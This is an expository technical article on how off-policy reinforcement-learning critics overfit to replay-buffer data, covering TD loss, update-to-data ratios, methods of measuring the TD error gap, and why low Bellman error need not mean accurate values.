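# Overfitting to replay-buffer data in off-policy reinforcement learning

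## How off-policy value learning reuses stored experience

In reinforcement learning, a program called the agent learns by trial and error to choose actions that earn a numerical reward. Many algorithms train two neural networks together, a policy that chooses the actions and a critic that estimates how much reward an action will bring in the long run. Off-policy algorithms save the agent's experience in a replay buffer and train the critic on it repeatedly. Older versions of the policy gathered most of that experience, so the critic can overfit to the buffer, reaching a low loss on the stored data while misjudging the states and actions that the newest policy produces. Since the policy learns from the critic's estimates, these errors affect its behaviour. *Addressing Function Approximation Error in Actor-Critic Methods* (Fujimoto, van Hoof and Meger, 2018) describes a feedback loop of this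 kind, in which a poor critic rates a poor action highly and the next policy update reinforces that action.

### Values and the TD loss

At each time step the agent observes a state $s$, takes an action $a$, and receives a reward $r$ and a next state $s'$. Together these four make up a transition. Vernade, Eberhard and colleagues (2026), in *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Control*, use a simulated runner called Half-Cheetah as their example: the actions are torques on its six joints, and the aim is to run as far as possible in the time allowed. A policy $\pi$ maps each state to an action, or to a probability distribution over actions. The return is the sum of the rewards from a given step onwards, with later rewards shrunk by a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1:

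$$R_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$$

At $\gamma = 0.99$, a common setting, a reward 100 steps away counts for about 37% of its face value.

The Q-function $Q^\pi(s,a)$ is the expected return from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and following policy $\pi$ afterwards. The critic $Q_\theta$ is a network with weights $\theta$ that estimates $Q^\pi$. Because the Q-function depends on the policy, the true value of a stored state and action can change when the policy changes, even though the stored transition does not.

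No dataset lists the true Q-values. The critic trains instead on a property they must have, the Bellman equation: the value of an action equals the expected reward plus the discounted value at the next step. The squared temporal-difference (TD) loss measures how far the critic is from satisfying that equation on the buffer $\mathcal{D}$:

$$L(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{(s,a,r,s')\sim\mathcal{D},\; a'\sim\pi(\cdot\mid s')}\left[\big(Q_\theta(s,a) - y\big)^2\right], \qquad y = r + \gamma\, Q_{\bar\theta}(s',a')$$

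Here $y$ is the target, and the difference inside the square is the TD error. $Q_{\bar\theta}$ is the target network, a delayed copy of the critic. Building a target from the learner's own estimate is called bootstrapping.

The stored state $s$, action $a$, reward and next state $s'$ record what happened when an earlier policy acted, and they never change. The current policy picks the next action $a'$ again each time the algorithm draws the transition. *An Invitation to Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Jaeger and Geiger, 2023) points out that the algorithm therefore has to recompute a stored sample's target each time it reuses the sample. Recomputing the target lets old data inform the value of a new policy, but it can also introduce unsupported values. The buffer may hold no example of $a'$ in $s'$, in which case the target for $(s,a)$ includes a value that has never been checked against an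 observed reward.

Small leftover TD errors can do a lot of damage. Write $\delta$ for the amount by which the target exceeds the estimate, and ignore the delay in the target network. Fujimoto and colleagues unroll the equation one step at a time and obtain

$$Q_\theta(s_t,a_t) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_{i\ge t}\gamma^{\,i-t}(r_i-\delta_i)\right]$$

The critic's value is the expected return minus the expected discounted sum of future TD errors. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a TD error of 0.1 in the same direction at every step produces an error of 10 in the value. The expectation is over the states and actions that the current policy visits, so the TD errors there determine how accurate the value is. Training reduces TD errors on data in the buffer, but a gradient step on one batch is not guaranteed to reduce errors outside that batch.

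### DQN, TD3 and SAC

The main algorithms differ in how they choose $a'$. *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues, 2013) presents DQN, a deep Q-network that has no separate policy network and takes whichever of a few discrete actions has the highest Q-value. Continuous actions, such as torques, are too numerous to search exhaustively, so actor-critic methods train a second network, the actor, to propose actions to which the critic assigns high values. TD3 (twin delayed deep deterministic policy gradient), from Fujimoto and colleagues, trains a deterministic actor, uses the lower of two critics' estimates in the target, adds a little noise to $a'$, and updates the actor once for every two critic updates. *Soft Actor-Critic Algorithms and Applications* (Haarnoja, Zhou and colleagues, 2018) describes SAC, which also uses the lower of two estimates,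 but its actor is stochastic and its objective includes a bonus for entropy, a measure of the actor's randomness.

Taking the lower estimate guards against overestimation, where the critic's values exceed the true expected return. A noisy critic overestimates the value of some actions and underestimates others, but choosing the action with the highest estimate tends to select one that is overestimated.

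### One training cycle

For example, Vernade and colleagues start SAC on Half-Cheetah with 100 steps of random actions so that the buffer is not empty. Each environment step then runs as follows.

1. The current policy picks an action, and the simulator returns a reward and the next state.
2. The algorithm adds the transition to the buffer. The buffer is a queue of fixed size, here 100,000 transitions, and once it is full the oldest transition drops out.
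3. The algorithm draws a batch of 256 transitions at random from the buffer.
4. For each transition in the batch, the current policy picks $a'$ at $s'$, the target network supplies a value for that pair, and the algorithm computes $y$. If the episode ended there, the target is the reward alone.
5. The critic takes one gradient step that moves $Q_\theta(s,a)$ towards $y$. The gradient treats $y$ as a constant.
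6. The actor takes one gradient step towards actions with higher critic values. This step uses only the states in the batch.
7. The target network moves a small fraction $\tau$ of the way towards the critic: $\bar\theta \leftarrow \tau\theta + (1-\tau)\bar\theta$.

In step 6, the actor generates new actions at stored states, and only the critic evaluates them. The stored actions and rewards can therefore constrain the actor only through what the critic has learned.

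Step 7 is there because every critic update would otherwise shift the targets as well. The 2013 version of DQN had no separate target network; the 2015 version added one and updated it only at intervals. Haarnoja and colleagues set $\tau$ to 0.005, which makes the target network roughly an average over the last 200 critic updates. The effect of this delay depends on the actor. On Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, Fujimoto and colleagues compared target networks that copied the critic at every update with slower ones. With the policy fixed, the value estimates converged similarly at every speed. When the policy was also learning from the critic, including its errors, fast-moving targets made the estimates wildly wrong.

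### Counting the reuse

The update-to-data (UTD) ratio is the number of gradient steps per environment step. Some authors call it the replay ratio, and the survey *Scaling DRL for Decision Making* (2025) treats the two names as the same quantity. An agent that takes 100,000 environment steps at a ratio of 8 makes 800,000 gradient steps. With batches of 256, it makes 204.8 million draws from 100,000 stored transitions, so each transition is drawn about 2,000 times on average.

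The average number of times each transition is drawn equals the update-to-data (UTD) ratio times the batch size. Over a long run, buffer size doesn't affect this average, because a larger buffer makes a given transition less likely to be drawn at each update but keeps it for longer. Even cautious settings reuse each transition many times. On Atari, DQN makes one update every four steps, according to *Deep Double Q-learning* (2025), so with batches of 32 it draws each transition 8 times on average. TD3 and SAC make one update per step with batches of 100 and 256, so their averages are 100 and 256 draws.

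Draws are spread unevenly around these averages. If the buffer keeps every transition and sampling is uniform, a transition from step 1,000 of the run above is drawn about 9,400 times by the end, and one from step 90,000 a little over 200 times. The most frequently sampled transitions therefore come from the earliest policies, which usually resemble the current policy least.

Standard off-policy algorithms usually make at most one update per environment step to avoid overfitting, as *R2R2* (2026) notes, while more recent work favours around 20 to learn faster from the same amount of experience. In *Randomized Ensembled Double Q-Learning*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2021) compared their algorithm, REDQ, with MBPO, which makes 20 to 40 updates per step and supplements real data with transitions from a learned model of the environment. REDQ matched MBPO at 20 updates per step using only real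 data. It uses ten critics and computes each target from the lower estimate of a random pair.

Plain SAC at the same ratio of 20 did poorly on the hardest tasks, Ant and Humanoid. Chen and colleagues ran the current policy and compared the critic's values with the returns the policy obtained. The errors varied widely across state-action pairs. Such uneven errors can reverse the critic's ranking of actions, which a uniform error would leave intact. The researchers did not compare these errors with the loss on the buffer, so their result shows that the critic was misleading, but not how well it fitted its data.

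### On-policy, off-policy and offline learning

On-policy algorithms avoid most of the mismatch by not keeping old data. PPO (proximal policy optimisation), the best-known of them, collects new transitions with the current policy, trains on them for a few passes, and then discards them. *Policy as Data* (2026) adds that PPO uses clipping or a penalty to limit how much the policy can change during those passes.

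Methods that don't reuse stored experience need more interaction with the environment, which can determine the choice of method on real hardware. Haarnoja and colleagues used soft actor-critic (SAC), an off-policy method, to train a small four-legged robot to walk in about two hours, or 160,000 steps. They note that too many falls would eventually damage the robot. They also used SAC to train a robotic hand to turn a valve from readings of the valve's position. This took 3 hours, compared with 7.4 hours in an earlier report of PPO, an on-policy method, on the same task.

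Off-policy algorithms keep the data they collect, and a typical buffer mixes transitions from a long series of policies. Mnih and colleagues stored past transitions partly to reuse them. They also noted that sampling at random breaks up the strong correlation between successive frames of a game, and that averaging over many past policies smooths the training distribution and damps oscillations. This mixing also makes the data less representative of what the current policy does.

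The theory behind actor updates weights each state by how often the current policy visits it. Vernade and colleagues observe that practical algorithms typically ignore this weighting and use whatever states the buffer supplies. They warn that this mismatch can lead to suboptimal policies, but they also cite some theoretical and empirical evidence that it causes no trouble when the networks are large enough. Whether it does harm in a given case is an empirical question. They also note that TD updates can diverge with neural networks, and that neither SAC nor TD3 has been proven to avoid this.

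Offline reinforcement learning is the extreme case because it uses no experience from the current policy. It skips the first two steps of the cycle and trains on a fixed dataset, so the agent never collects new transitions that could show an estimate is wrong.

### The simulated benchmarks

Most of the evidence on this kind of overfitting comes from simulated control tasks. OpenAI Gym is a collection of tasks with a common programming interface. Its control tasks, including Hopper, Half-Cheetah, Ant and Humanoid, run in the physics simulator MuJoCo. The DeepMind Control Suite is another set of MuJoCo tasks, with its own version of the cheetah. HumanoidBench is a more recent and harder set, in which a simulated humanoid robot has to move around and handle objects. In simulation, researchers can run the current policy for as many extra episodes as they like and compare the critic's value estimates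 with the returns the policy actually gets.

### Where the analogy with supervised learning breaks down

In supervised learning, the labels are fixed before training starts, and the training and test examples usually come from the same distribution. Overfitting appears as a gap between the error on training examples and the error on fresh ones. A critic can also overfit in this way by memorising its batches. But Mnih and colleagues noted in 2013 that the targets in Q-learning depend on the network's own weights. A low loss therefore doesn't mean that the critic's value estimates are correct.

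Jaeger and Geiger describe an extreme case called self-overfitting. If the critic outputs nearly the same constant for every input, its estimate and the bootstrapped part of the target almost cancel, and the loss shrinks to roughly the squared reward. In a task where most rewards are zero, such a critic has a very low loss even though it cannot tell a good action from a bad one.

The learner also influences the data it collects. Mnih and colleagues give the example of a game in which moving left looks best, so new samples come mostly from the left-hand side until the estimates change to favour moving right, and then the samples come mostly from the right. According to *Deep Double Q-learning*, each parameter update can alter the agent's behaviour, usually substantially. This feedback can correct some errors, because an actor that shifts towards an overrated action will try it, and the disappointing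 reward then enters the buffer. But these corrections arrive only as fast as the agent collects new data. At a UTD ratio of 8, the critic is updated eight times for each new transition, almost entirely on old data.

Validating on held-out data, the usual remedy, is of limited use in off-policy value learning. Held-out transitions can reveal memorisation, but they come from the same past policies as the training data, so a critic may predict them well and still be wrong about the states and actions the current policy is moving towards.

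## How the gap in TD error is measured

The training loss covers only stored transitions, so finding out how well a critic does elsewhere means computing the same loss on other data. The measurement needs three mean squared TD errors, all for the same critic at the same point in training. The target network stays the same each time, and the current policy always picks the next action $a'$. Only the source of the transitions $(s,a,r,s')$ differs:

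- The training TD error, $E_{\text{train}}$, uses transitions in the buffer that the critic trains on.
- The held-out TD error, $E_{\text{held}}$, uses transitions from the same collection policies that the critic never trains on.
- The current-policy TD error, $E_{\text{cur}}$, uses transitions that the current policy generates.

The TD error gap is the current-policy error minus the training error. Adding and subtracting the held-out error splits it in two:

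$$E_{\text{cur}} - E_{\text{train}} = \underbrace{(E_{\text{held}} - E_{\text{train}})}_{\text{memorisation part}} + \underbrace{(E_{\text{cur}} - E_{\text{held}})}_{\text{shift part}}$$

The training and held-out transitions come from the same policies, so a difference between their errors means the critic has fitted details of its training sample. The held-out and current-policy transitions are both new to the critic, so a difference between their errors comes from the change of policy.

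Suppose the three errors are 0.10, 0.14 and 0.30. The gap is 0.20, with a memorisation part of 0.04 and a shift part of 0.16. A researcher who checked only held-out data would measure only the memorisation part and might conclude that the critic generalises well. If the errors were 0.10, 0.26 and 0.30 instead, the gap would still be 0.20, but 0.16 of it would be memorisation, and more data from the old policies would be a sensible remedy.

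The shift part can be negative. For example, a robot that has learned to stand still visits states whose values are easy to predict, so its current-policy error may be lower than its held-out error. The shift part can also grow for reasons that have little to do with generalisation, such as the current policy earning larger rewards, which makes all its TD errors grow in proportion.

### Four ways to measure it

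The most direct way to measure the current-policy error is to run the current policy for some extra episodes, keep those transitions out of the buffer, and average the squared TD error over them. On a real robot, those episodes take time and cause wear. Four studies measure some or all of the gap, each in a different way.

Li, Kumar and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning Requires Regulating Overfitting*, hold out whole episodes. In their online algorithm, the agent collects one held-out episode after every ten training episodes and chooses its actions in the same way for both. The held-out episodes go into a separate store that grows alongside the replay buffer. They count towards the agent's total experience, so the check requires about a tenth more data. Holding out whole episodes is sensible because successive states are nearly identical, and a critic trained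 on the steps just before and after a held-out transition would have a low TD error on that transition.

This procedure measures the memorisation part but not the shift part. The targets keep changing during training, so Li and colleagues write that a high held-out error cannot by itself prove overfitting. They treat it as a sign that training at a high UTD ratio is going wrong.

In *Value-Based Deep RL Scales Predictably*, Rybkin, Nauman and colleagues (2025) compare the TD loss on random samples from the buffer with the loss on the 16 newest transitions, which requires no separate store. The current policy, or one only a few updates older, produced those 16 transitions, so the comparison approximates the whole gap with very little overhead, though it does not separate the gap's two parts.

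An appendix to the paper defines overfitting as training loss minus validation loss, which has the opposite sign to the TD error gap. A critic that does worse on new data therefore gets a negative score. The critic in the example would score 0.10 − 0.30 = −0.20. The order of the terms may be a mistake, because the paper elsewhere describes overfitting as increasing with the UTD ratio.

Sixteen consecutive transitions are also a small and unrepresentative sample. They cover 1.6% of a 1,000-step episode, perhaps a single stride. Their errors are also correlated. If the average correlation between pairs were 0.5 (again an invented figure), the 16 would carry about as much information as two independent transitions. A single measurement is therefore very noisy, but averaging over many points in training and several random seeds reduces the noise.

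The critic may also have trained on the newest transitions already, unless the algorithm keeps them out of its batches. At a UTD ratio of 8, with batches of 256 and 100,000 stored transitions, the algorithm has drawn the oldest of the 16 newest transitions about 0.3 times on average, which has little effect. Early in a run, with only 5,000 transitions stored, it has drawn that transition about 6.5 times on average.

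Voelcker, Hussing and colleagues (2024), in *MAD-TD*, use the simulator to measure both parts. While a TD3 agent trains on a simulated dog, each new transition has a 5% chance of going into a validation buffer. At regular intervals, the researchers compute the critic's loss on that buffer. They then reset the simulator to each validation state, let the current policy choose an action, simulate the result, and compute the loss again. They find a gap at both steps. They reserve the word "overfitting" for the gap between training and validation data and call the failure on the current policy's actions "misgeneralization".

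However, the procedure captures only the change in the policy's actions, not the change in the states it visits, because the new actions start from old states. If a simulated animal used to fall over and can now walk, many of the validation states still show it falling, so the procedure measures the critic's error on the current policy's actions in the middle of a fall. Voelcker and colleagues acknowledge the same limit in the artificial data that their method adds to training. The procedure also requires a simulator that can start from any stored state, which rules out real robots.

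Their critic outputs probabilities over 151 bins of possible values, and its loss is the cross-entropy between those probabilities and a smoothed version of the target. Even a perfect prediction has a positive cross-entropy, because the smoothed target is spread over several bins. The loss curves can be compared with one another, but not with squared TD errors from other papers, which have different units.

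Fu, Kumar and colleagues (2019), in *Diagnosing Bottlenecks in Deep Q-learning Algorithms*, worked with problems small enough to calculate everything exactly, such as grid mazes and a pendulum with a limited number of positions. They measured the Bellman error, which is the TD error averaged over every possible outcome of an action. Their "loss shift" takes the Q-function at iteration $t$ and compares its squared Bellman error under two successive training distributions, $\mu^{t}$ and $\mu^{t+1}$:

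$$\mathbb{E}_{\mu^{t+1}}\big[(Q^t-\mathcal{T}Q^t)^2\big]-\mathbb{E}_{\mu^{t}}\big[(Q^t-\mathcal{T}Q^t)^2\big]$$

Here $\mathcal{T}Q^t$ is the exact expected target. The calculation covers every state and action without sampling, so the loss shift measures only the effect of a changing distribution, not memorisation.

The loss shift measures change over only one iteration, though, and the current policy may have been drifting away from the buffer for thousands. Fu and colleagues represent a replay buffer as the average of the distributions of all policies so far. The hundredth policy therefore gets a weight of 1/100, and the loss shift is only a hundredth of the difference between the error on the new policy and the error on the old mixture. With a shift part of 0.16, the loss shift would be 0.0016. They report that replay buffers greatly reduce the loss shift compared with on-policy training,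 but averaging alone would have that effect even if the critic had a large error on the newest policy.

The table applies the four procedures to the critic with errors of 0.10, 0.14 and 0.30, supposing that they all used squared TD error.

| Procedure | Reading | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out episodes (Li and colleagues) | 0.04 | The shift part |
| 16 newest transitions (Rybkin and colleagues) | About −0.20 as printed, with a lot of noise | The split between the two parts |
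| Simulator resets (Voelcker and colleagues) | 0.04, plus whatever share of the 0.16 comes from new actions | The change in visited states |
| Loss shift (Fu and colleagues) | 0.0016 at the hundredth policy | Memorisation, and drift over earlier iterations |

### Noise, reward scale and constant offsets

Even a perfectly measured gap would inherit the weaknesses of squared TD error. One of these is noise in the target. For a fixed state and action, the target $y$ varies with the reward, the next state and the next action, and the expected squared error has two terms:

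$$\mathbb{E}\big[(Q_\theta(s,a)-y)^2\big]=\big(Q_\theta(s,a)-\mathbb{E}[y]\big)^2+\operatorname{Var}(y)$$

Only the squared Bellman error, the term containing $Q_\theta$, depends on how close the critic's estimate is to the expected target. For example, if an action ends the episode with a reward of +1 or −1 with equal probability, its true value is 0, but a critic that predicts exactly 0 still has a mean squared TD error of 1. The shift part can therefore be larger when the current policy runs faster and meets more varied outcomes, even if the critic has not become less accurate.

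Subtracting the noise would require at least two independent outcomes of the same action in the same state, and a buffer normally holds one. This is called the double-sampling problem. *Oracle Inequalities for Model Selection in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022) identifies it as the main obstacle to choosing between models by their Bellman error on validation data. The problem is smaller in the MuJoCo tasks because the simulator is deterministic. If the policy is also deterministic, the TD error equals the Bellman error. SAC's random actions reintroduce some of the noise, but Li and colleagues avoid this in their offline analysis by using the mean action in the target.

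TD error also depends on the scale of the rewards. Multiplying every reward by 10 multiplies the values by 10 and the squared errors by 100, so squared errors of 0.10, 0.14 and 0.30 become 10, 14 and 30. The scale also grows gradually within a run, because an agent receives larger rewards as it improves. Li and colleagues point out that choosing among separately trained agents by lowest held-out error would tend to pick the one that had made the least progress. Fu and colleagues divide errors by the return of an expert policy to account for differences in scale between tasks.

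Conversely, a constant offset in the critic's values can leave the TD error small, because it shifts the estimate and the target by almost the same amount. If the values are all 10 too high and $\gamma = 0.99$, the TD error is only 0.1 in magnitude, or 0.01 when squared, which is a tenth of the training error in the example. If an episode reaches a terminal state, the last target is the reward alone, so the full error of 10 appears, but only on that transition.

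A uniform offset doesn't change the ranking of actions, but TD error can also stay small when the mistakes are more harmful, as long as the errors at successive steps have the same sign and a similar size.

### Why low Bellman error does not mean accurate values

Fujimoto, Meger and colleagues (2022), in *Why Should I Trust You, Bellman?*, turned this into a general argument. (The lead author is the one who introduced TD3.) Write $\Delta$ for the value error, the critic's estimate minus the true value, and $\epsilon$ for the Bellman error. The true values satisfy the Bellman equation, so they drop out when one side is subtracted from the other, leaving

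$$\epsilon(s,a)=\Delta(s,a)-\gamma\,\mathbb{E}\big[\Delta(s',a')\big]$$

Value errors cancel in the Bellman error when they have the same sign, but not when their signs are random. At $\gamma=0.99$, a critic that is too high by 100 everywhere and a critic that is off by 1 with a random sign at each state and action both have an average absolute Bellman error of 1. Fujimoto and colleagues prove that, at this $\gamma$, an average absolute Bellman error of 1 on the policy's own states and actions is compatible with an average value error anywhere between about 0.5 and 100, and there are cases that reach each end of that range.

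Those bounds assume that the Bellman error is measured everywhere the policy visits. When transitions are missing, the value error has no upper limit. For example, suppose there are two states, $s_0$ and $s_1$, and no rewards, so every true value is 0. The dataset holds one transition, from $s_0$ to $s_1$, and the discount factor is 0.99. If the critic assigns 99 to $s_0$ and 100 to $s_1$, the Bellman error on that transition is $99 - 0.99 \times 100 = 0$, but the value of $s_0$ is wrong by 99. Multiplying both values by any constant keeps the Bellman error at 0, so the value error can be arbitrarily large.

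Held-out data from the same policy would not reveal the problem here, since it would contain the same transition again. To reveal it, the current policy would have to act in $s_1$. If its action there leads back to $s_1$, the TD error is $100 - 0.99 \times 100 = 1$, which shows that something is wrong but gives little idea of how much. This example is the clearest reason to measure the TD error on data from the current policy as well as on held-out data.

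The researchers then checked whether these problems turn up in practice. They took a fully trained TD3 policy for each of five MuJoCo tasks and trained critics to estimate its value. The data came either from the policy itself or from versions with added noise, at levels from 0.1 to 0.5. The noise level set both the chance of a completely random action and the size of the disturbance to the others. They compared three training methods:

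- Bellman residual minimisation (BRM) reduces the Bellman error directly and can do so by adjusting the target as well as the estimate.
- Fitted Q-evaluation (FQE) holds the target fixed during each update, as DQN, TD3 and SAC do.
- Monte Carlo training fits the returns that the policy actually obtained, without any bootstrapping.

With a million transitions collected by the policy being evaluated, Bellman residual minimization (BRM) had the lowest Bellman error, followed by fitted Q-evaluation (FQE) and then Monte Carlo, but BRM typically had the highest value error. On Ant, BRM's mean squared Bellman error was 2.54, compared with 37.95 for FQE, but its value error was 16% of the average true value, compared with 11% for FQE.

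The contrast was much larger with noisier data. On Half-Cheetah, going from the policy's own data to the noisiest dataset reduced BRM's Bellman error from 0.96 to 0.09 but raised its value error from 3% to 50%. On the noisiest dataset, FQE's Bellman error was 144, about 1,600 times higher than BRM's, but its value error was half of BRM's. The researchers computed these errors on separate test data, so measuring Bellman error on held-out transitions would not have revealed BRM's high value error.

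Missing data cannot be the whole explanation. In another experiment, the team trained critics on a single Half-Cheetah episode of 1,000 transitions, which included all the relevant ones. BRM's average value error was 57 times its average Bellman error, FQE's was 12 times, and for Monte Carlo the two were equal. Plots of the individual steps showed long runs of value errors with the same sign, which cancel in the Bellman error.

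BRM is an extreme case here because standard deep critics do not train that way. The results for FQE are more relevant, and they are still evidence against comparing different algorithms by TD error. Fujimoto and colleagues also found that FQE's own loss, which uses the delayed target, tracked accuracy no better than the Bellman error did.

### Comparing critics on the same data

The same paper contains evidence for a narrower use of TD error. When the researchers compared only critics trained by the same method and measured both errors on the target policy's own transitions, the Bellman error usually increased with the value error. For BRM, the correlations ranged from 0.74 to 0.99 across the five tasks. For FQE, they were between 0.72 and 0.81 on four tasks but only 0.11 on Humanoid. The researchers' explanation is that critics trained in the same way tend to have similar biases, so the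 hidden part of the error is similar for all of them.

On test data from a slightly noisy version of the policy, FQE's correlations ranged from 0.85 on Hopper to −0.90 on Walker2d, another simulated walking robot, and BRM's were negative on every task. Among critics of the same type, then, error on the current policy's data is a fairly good guide to accuracy, but lower error on held-out data from other policies can go with lower accuracy.

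Li and colleagues nevertheless make a practical case for held-out error. They trained agents with different settings on one shared buffer and evaluated them on the same held-out episodes, so that no agent could get a lower error merely by collecting smaller rewards. Choosing the UTD ratio by held-out TD error led to better performance, on average, than choosing it by training error or by either of two measures of overestimation. Their aim was to rank settings by the return of the resulting policy, and held-out error can help with that even if it doesn't measure how accurate any particular critic is. There were exceptions, and a critic with a large constant offset could still have a low held-out error.

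Critics that share data still compute their own targets. If a critic's values vary more across next states, its targets are noisier, which alone raises its squared error. Fu and colleagues removed this difference in targets in their small problems. They recorded the sequence of Q-functions from one ordinary training run and made every later experiment fit the targets from that sequence, using different amounts of data. Every network was then solving the same series of regression problems, so they could calculate the exact error under the current policy's distribution and compare it across experiments.

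A similar argument applies in offline reinforcement learning, where researchers may have to choose between finished policies without running them. Early attempts to do this by Bellman error gave poor results, and many researchers gave up on the idea. In *Revisiting Bellman Errors for Offline Model Selection*, Zitovsky, de Marchi and colleagues (2023) set out conditions under which the method should work and proposed a more accurate estimator of the mean squared Bellman error. Their estimator selected policies well on several tasks with discrete actions, including Atari games. Like the experiments on shared data, this suggests that Bellman error can be useful for selection if the comparison and the estimator are suitable.

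### Two interpretations of TD error

Everything so far has taken the TD error to be the target minus the critic's estimate. Rojas and Lee (2026), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning and The Tale of Two Temporal Difference Errors*, call this the explicit TD error. They contrast it with an implicit TD error, which is the change that one update makes to the estimate, divided by the learning rate $\alpha$:

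$$\delta^{e}=y-Q_t(s,a),\qquad \delta^{i}=\frac{Q_{t+1}(s,a)-Q_t(s,a)}{\alpha}$$

Richard Sutton's 1988 paper on TD learning contains both ideas, and researchers have used them interchangeably since. When the values are stored in a table with one entry for each state and action, the two are identical, because the update changes the entry by exactly $\alpha$ times the TD error.

The implicit and explicit TD errors differ when a function replaces the table. For a linear critic, which multiplies a vector of features $x$ by a vector of weights, Rojas and Lee show that an update on a single transition gives $\delta^i = \delta^e \lVert x\rVert^2$. If the squared length of the feature vector is 4, the implicit error is four times the explicit one. Updating on a batch adds another difference because the update for one transition also changes the estimates for others with similar features. For a nonlinear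 network, no simple formula links the two errors.

In their experiments on a pendulum task, the difference was larger for a network with two hidden layers than for a linear critic. On the Atari game Breakout, it was larger for a DQN with 6.7 million weights than for one with 0.4 million. The difference shrank as learning stabilized. The choice between the explicit and implicit error matters most for algorithms that use the TD error to calculate another quantity, such as a running estimate of the average reward. On Breakout, that estimate could diverge with the explicit error and was more stable with the implicit error.

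The explicit error is still the appropriate one for measuring overfitting, because it compares an estimate with its target. The implicit error on a held-out transition would show how far training on other transitions had moved the estimate, and a large movement could be an improvement or a mistake. The size of the discrepancy that Rojas and Lee found also does not apply to the TD error gap, because they average signed errors over a batch. Errors of +1 and −1 therefore cancel to 0, whereas the mean squared error for the same pair is 1.

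## How a change of policy makes a good fit misleading

The shift part of the TD error gap arises because the current policy spends its time differently from the policies that filled the buffer. Write $d^\pi(s,a)$ for the share of the current policy's steps that consist of taking action $a$ in state $s$, and $\mu(s,a)$ for the same pair's share of the buffer. The ratio of these shares has two factors:

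$$\frac{d^\pi(s,a)}{\mu(s,a)}=\underbrace{\frac{d^\pi(s)}{\mu(s)}}_{\text{states visited}}\times\underbrace{\frac{\pi(a\mid s)}{\beta(a\mid s)}}_{\text{actions chosen}}$$

Here $\beta(a\mid s)$ is the proportion of stored visits to $s$ in which the agent took action $a$. *Low-Rank Adaptation for Critic Learning in Off-Policy Reinforcement Learning* (2026) includes a small example with both kinds of shift, a chain of 15 states with a goal at the right-hand end. The data come from a policy that moves left or right at random, and the critic has to evaluate a policy that always moves right. For the action "right", the action ratio is 1/0.5 = 2 in every state. The state ratio varies along the chain because the new policy heads for the goal while the old one wanders. If a state near the goal made up 4% of the data and 20% of the new policy's steps, its state ratio would be 5 and the combined ratio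 would be 2 × 5 = 10.

Two policies that start in the same place and always choose the same actions will visit the same states, but small differences in their actions can lead them to very different states. Jiang and Xie (2025), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces*, show how fast the mismatch can grow when it is measured over whole sequences of actions. With an action ratio of 2 at every step, the ratio for a 20-step sequence is $2^{20}$, or about a million. They also explain why this measure often overstates the mismatch. In an example with one state and two actions, the data come from random choices and the new policy always takes the same action. The ratio for sequences doubles with every step, but the ratio for the state-action pair stays at 2 however long the episode lasts. The ratio for pairs is the relevant one for a critic, because a critic learns values for state-action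 pairs.

Old actions do not by themselves harm a one-step target, because the current policy chooses the next action. They can harm a target that sums several stored rewards, as *Revisiting Critic Estimation in Soft Actor-Critic Algorithms* (2026) explains, because such a target follows the old policy's actions for several steps. With one-step targets, the problems come from the loss, which is weighted according to what the buffer contains, and from the critic's value estimates for next actions that are not in the buffer.

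### The density-ratio bound

Let $e(s,a)$ be the expected squared TD error for one state-action pair. It doesn't depend on where the pair came from, so the errors on the buffer and under the current policy differ only in their weights:

$$E_{\text{cur}}=\sum_{s,a}d^\pi(s,a)\,e(s,a)=\sum_{s,a}\mu(s,a)\,\frac{d^\pi(s,a)}{\mu(s,a)}\,e(s,a)\;\le\; C\sum_{s,a}\mu(s,a)\,e(s,a),\qquad C=\max_{s,a}\frac{d^\pi(s,a)}{\mu(s,a)}$$

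The error under the current policy is therefore at most the largest density ratio times the error on the buffer. Strictly, the sum on the right is the held-out error, because $\mu$ is the distribution the collection policies produce, not the particular sample the critic has fitted. Memorisation adds a further gap, between the error on that sample and the held-out error.

Suppose that one region of states and actions holds 1% of the buffer and 20% of the new policy's visits, and that the squared error is 4 inside the region and 0.01 outside. The averages are

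$$0.01\times4+0.99\times0.01\approx0.05\quad\text{(buffer)},\qquad 0.20\times4+0.80\times0.01\approx0.81\quad\text{(new policy)}$$

The error rises sixteenfold without any change to the critic. If visits inside the region are distributed like the data there, the largest ratio is 20 and the bound on the error is 1.0. Further training on the same buffer may not help much, because removing all the error outside the region would lower the buffer average by a fifth but the new policy's average by only 1%.

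The maximum ratio is an imprecise measure because it depends only on the worst-covered pair. *Q\* Approximation Schemes for Batch Reinforcement Learning* (2020) instead uses the squared ratio averaged over the buffer, which is never larger than the maximum ratio. In the example, this average is about 4.6, while the maximum is 20. With the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the average gives an upper bound of $\sqrt{4.6\times0.05}\approx0.48$ on the new policy's average absolute error, which is almost exactly the true value ($0.2\times2+0.8\times0.1=0.48$). The maximum ratio gives a bound of 1.0.

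Theorists call such measures concentrability coefficients. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) distinguishes a single-policy version, which requires only that the data cover the optimal policy, from the older all-policy version, which requires that they cover nearly everything. Some condition of this kind is necessary, because *Information-Theoretic Considerations in Batch Reinforcement Learning* (2019) proves that if the coefficient can be arbitrarily large, no algorithm is guaranteed to learn from a reasonable amount of data.

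In continuous control the coefficient is often infinite. *Approximate Universal Prediction under Interaction* (2026) points out that one visit to a state-action pair absent from the training data is enough to make it so. The paper instead uses the probability that an episode reaches a poorly covered pair. If returns lie between 0 and 1 and 5% of episodes reach such a pair, those episodes can change the average return by at most 0.05. TD3's actor outputs a single action from a continuous range, and the buffer will almost never contain that exact action. The density-ratio bound then gives no guarantee for TD3, and the critic's accuracy on that action depends on how well it generalises from nearby ones. SAC's randomised actor can keep the ratio finite, though possibly very large.

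### The unseen next action

Even when the buffer covers both the old policy and the new one well, training can rely on values it never directly corrects. Voelcker and colleagues illustrate this with a buffer that holds the paths of both policies. Suppose the old policy went from the start to state A and turned left there, while the new policy goes from the start to state B. If the new policy would turn right at A, the target for the stored step from the start to A is the reward plus $\gamma Q(A,\text{right})$. Training uses this value whenever it samples that step, but it can't correct the value directly because the buffer contains no right turn at A.

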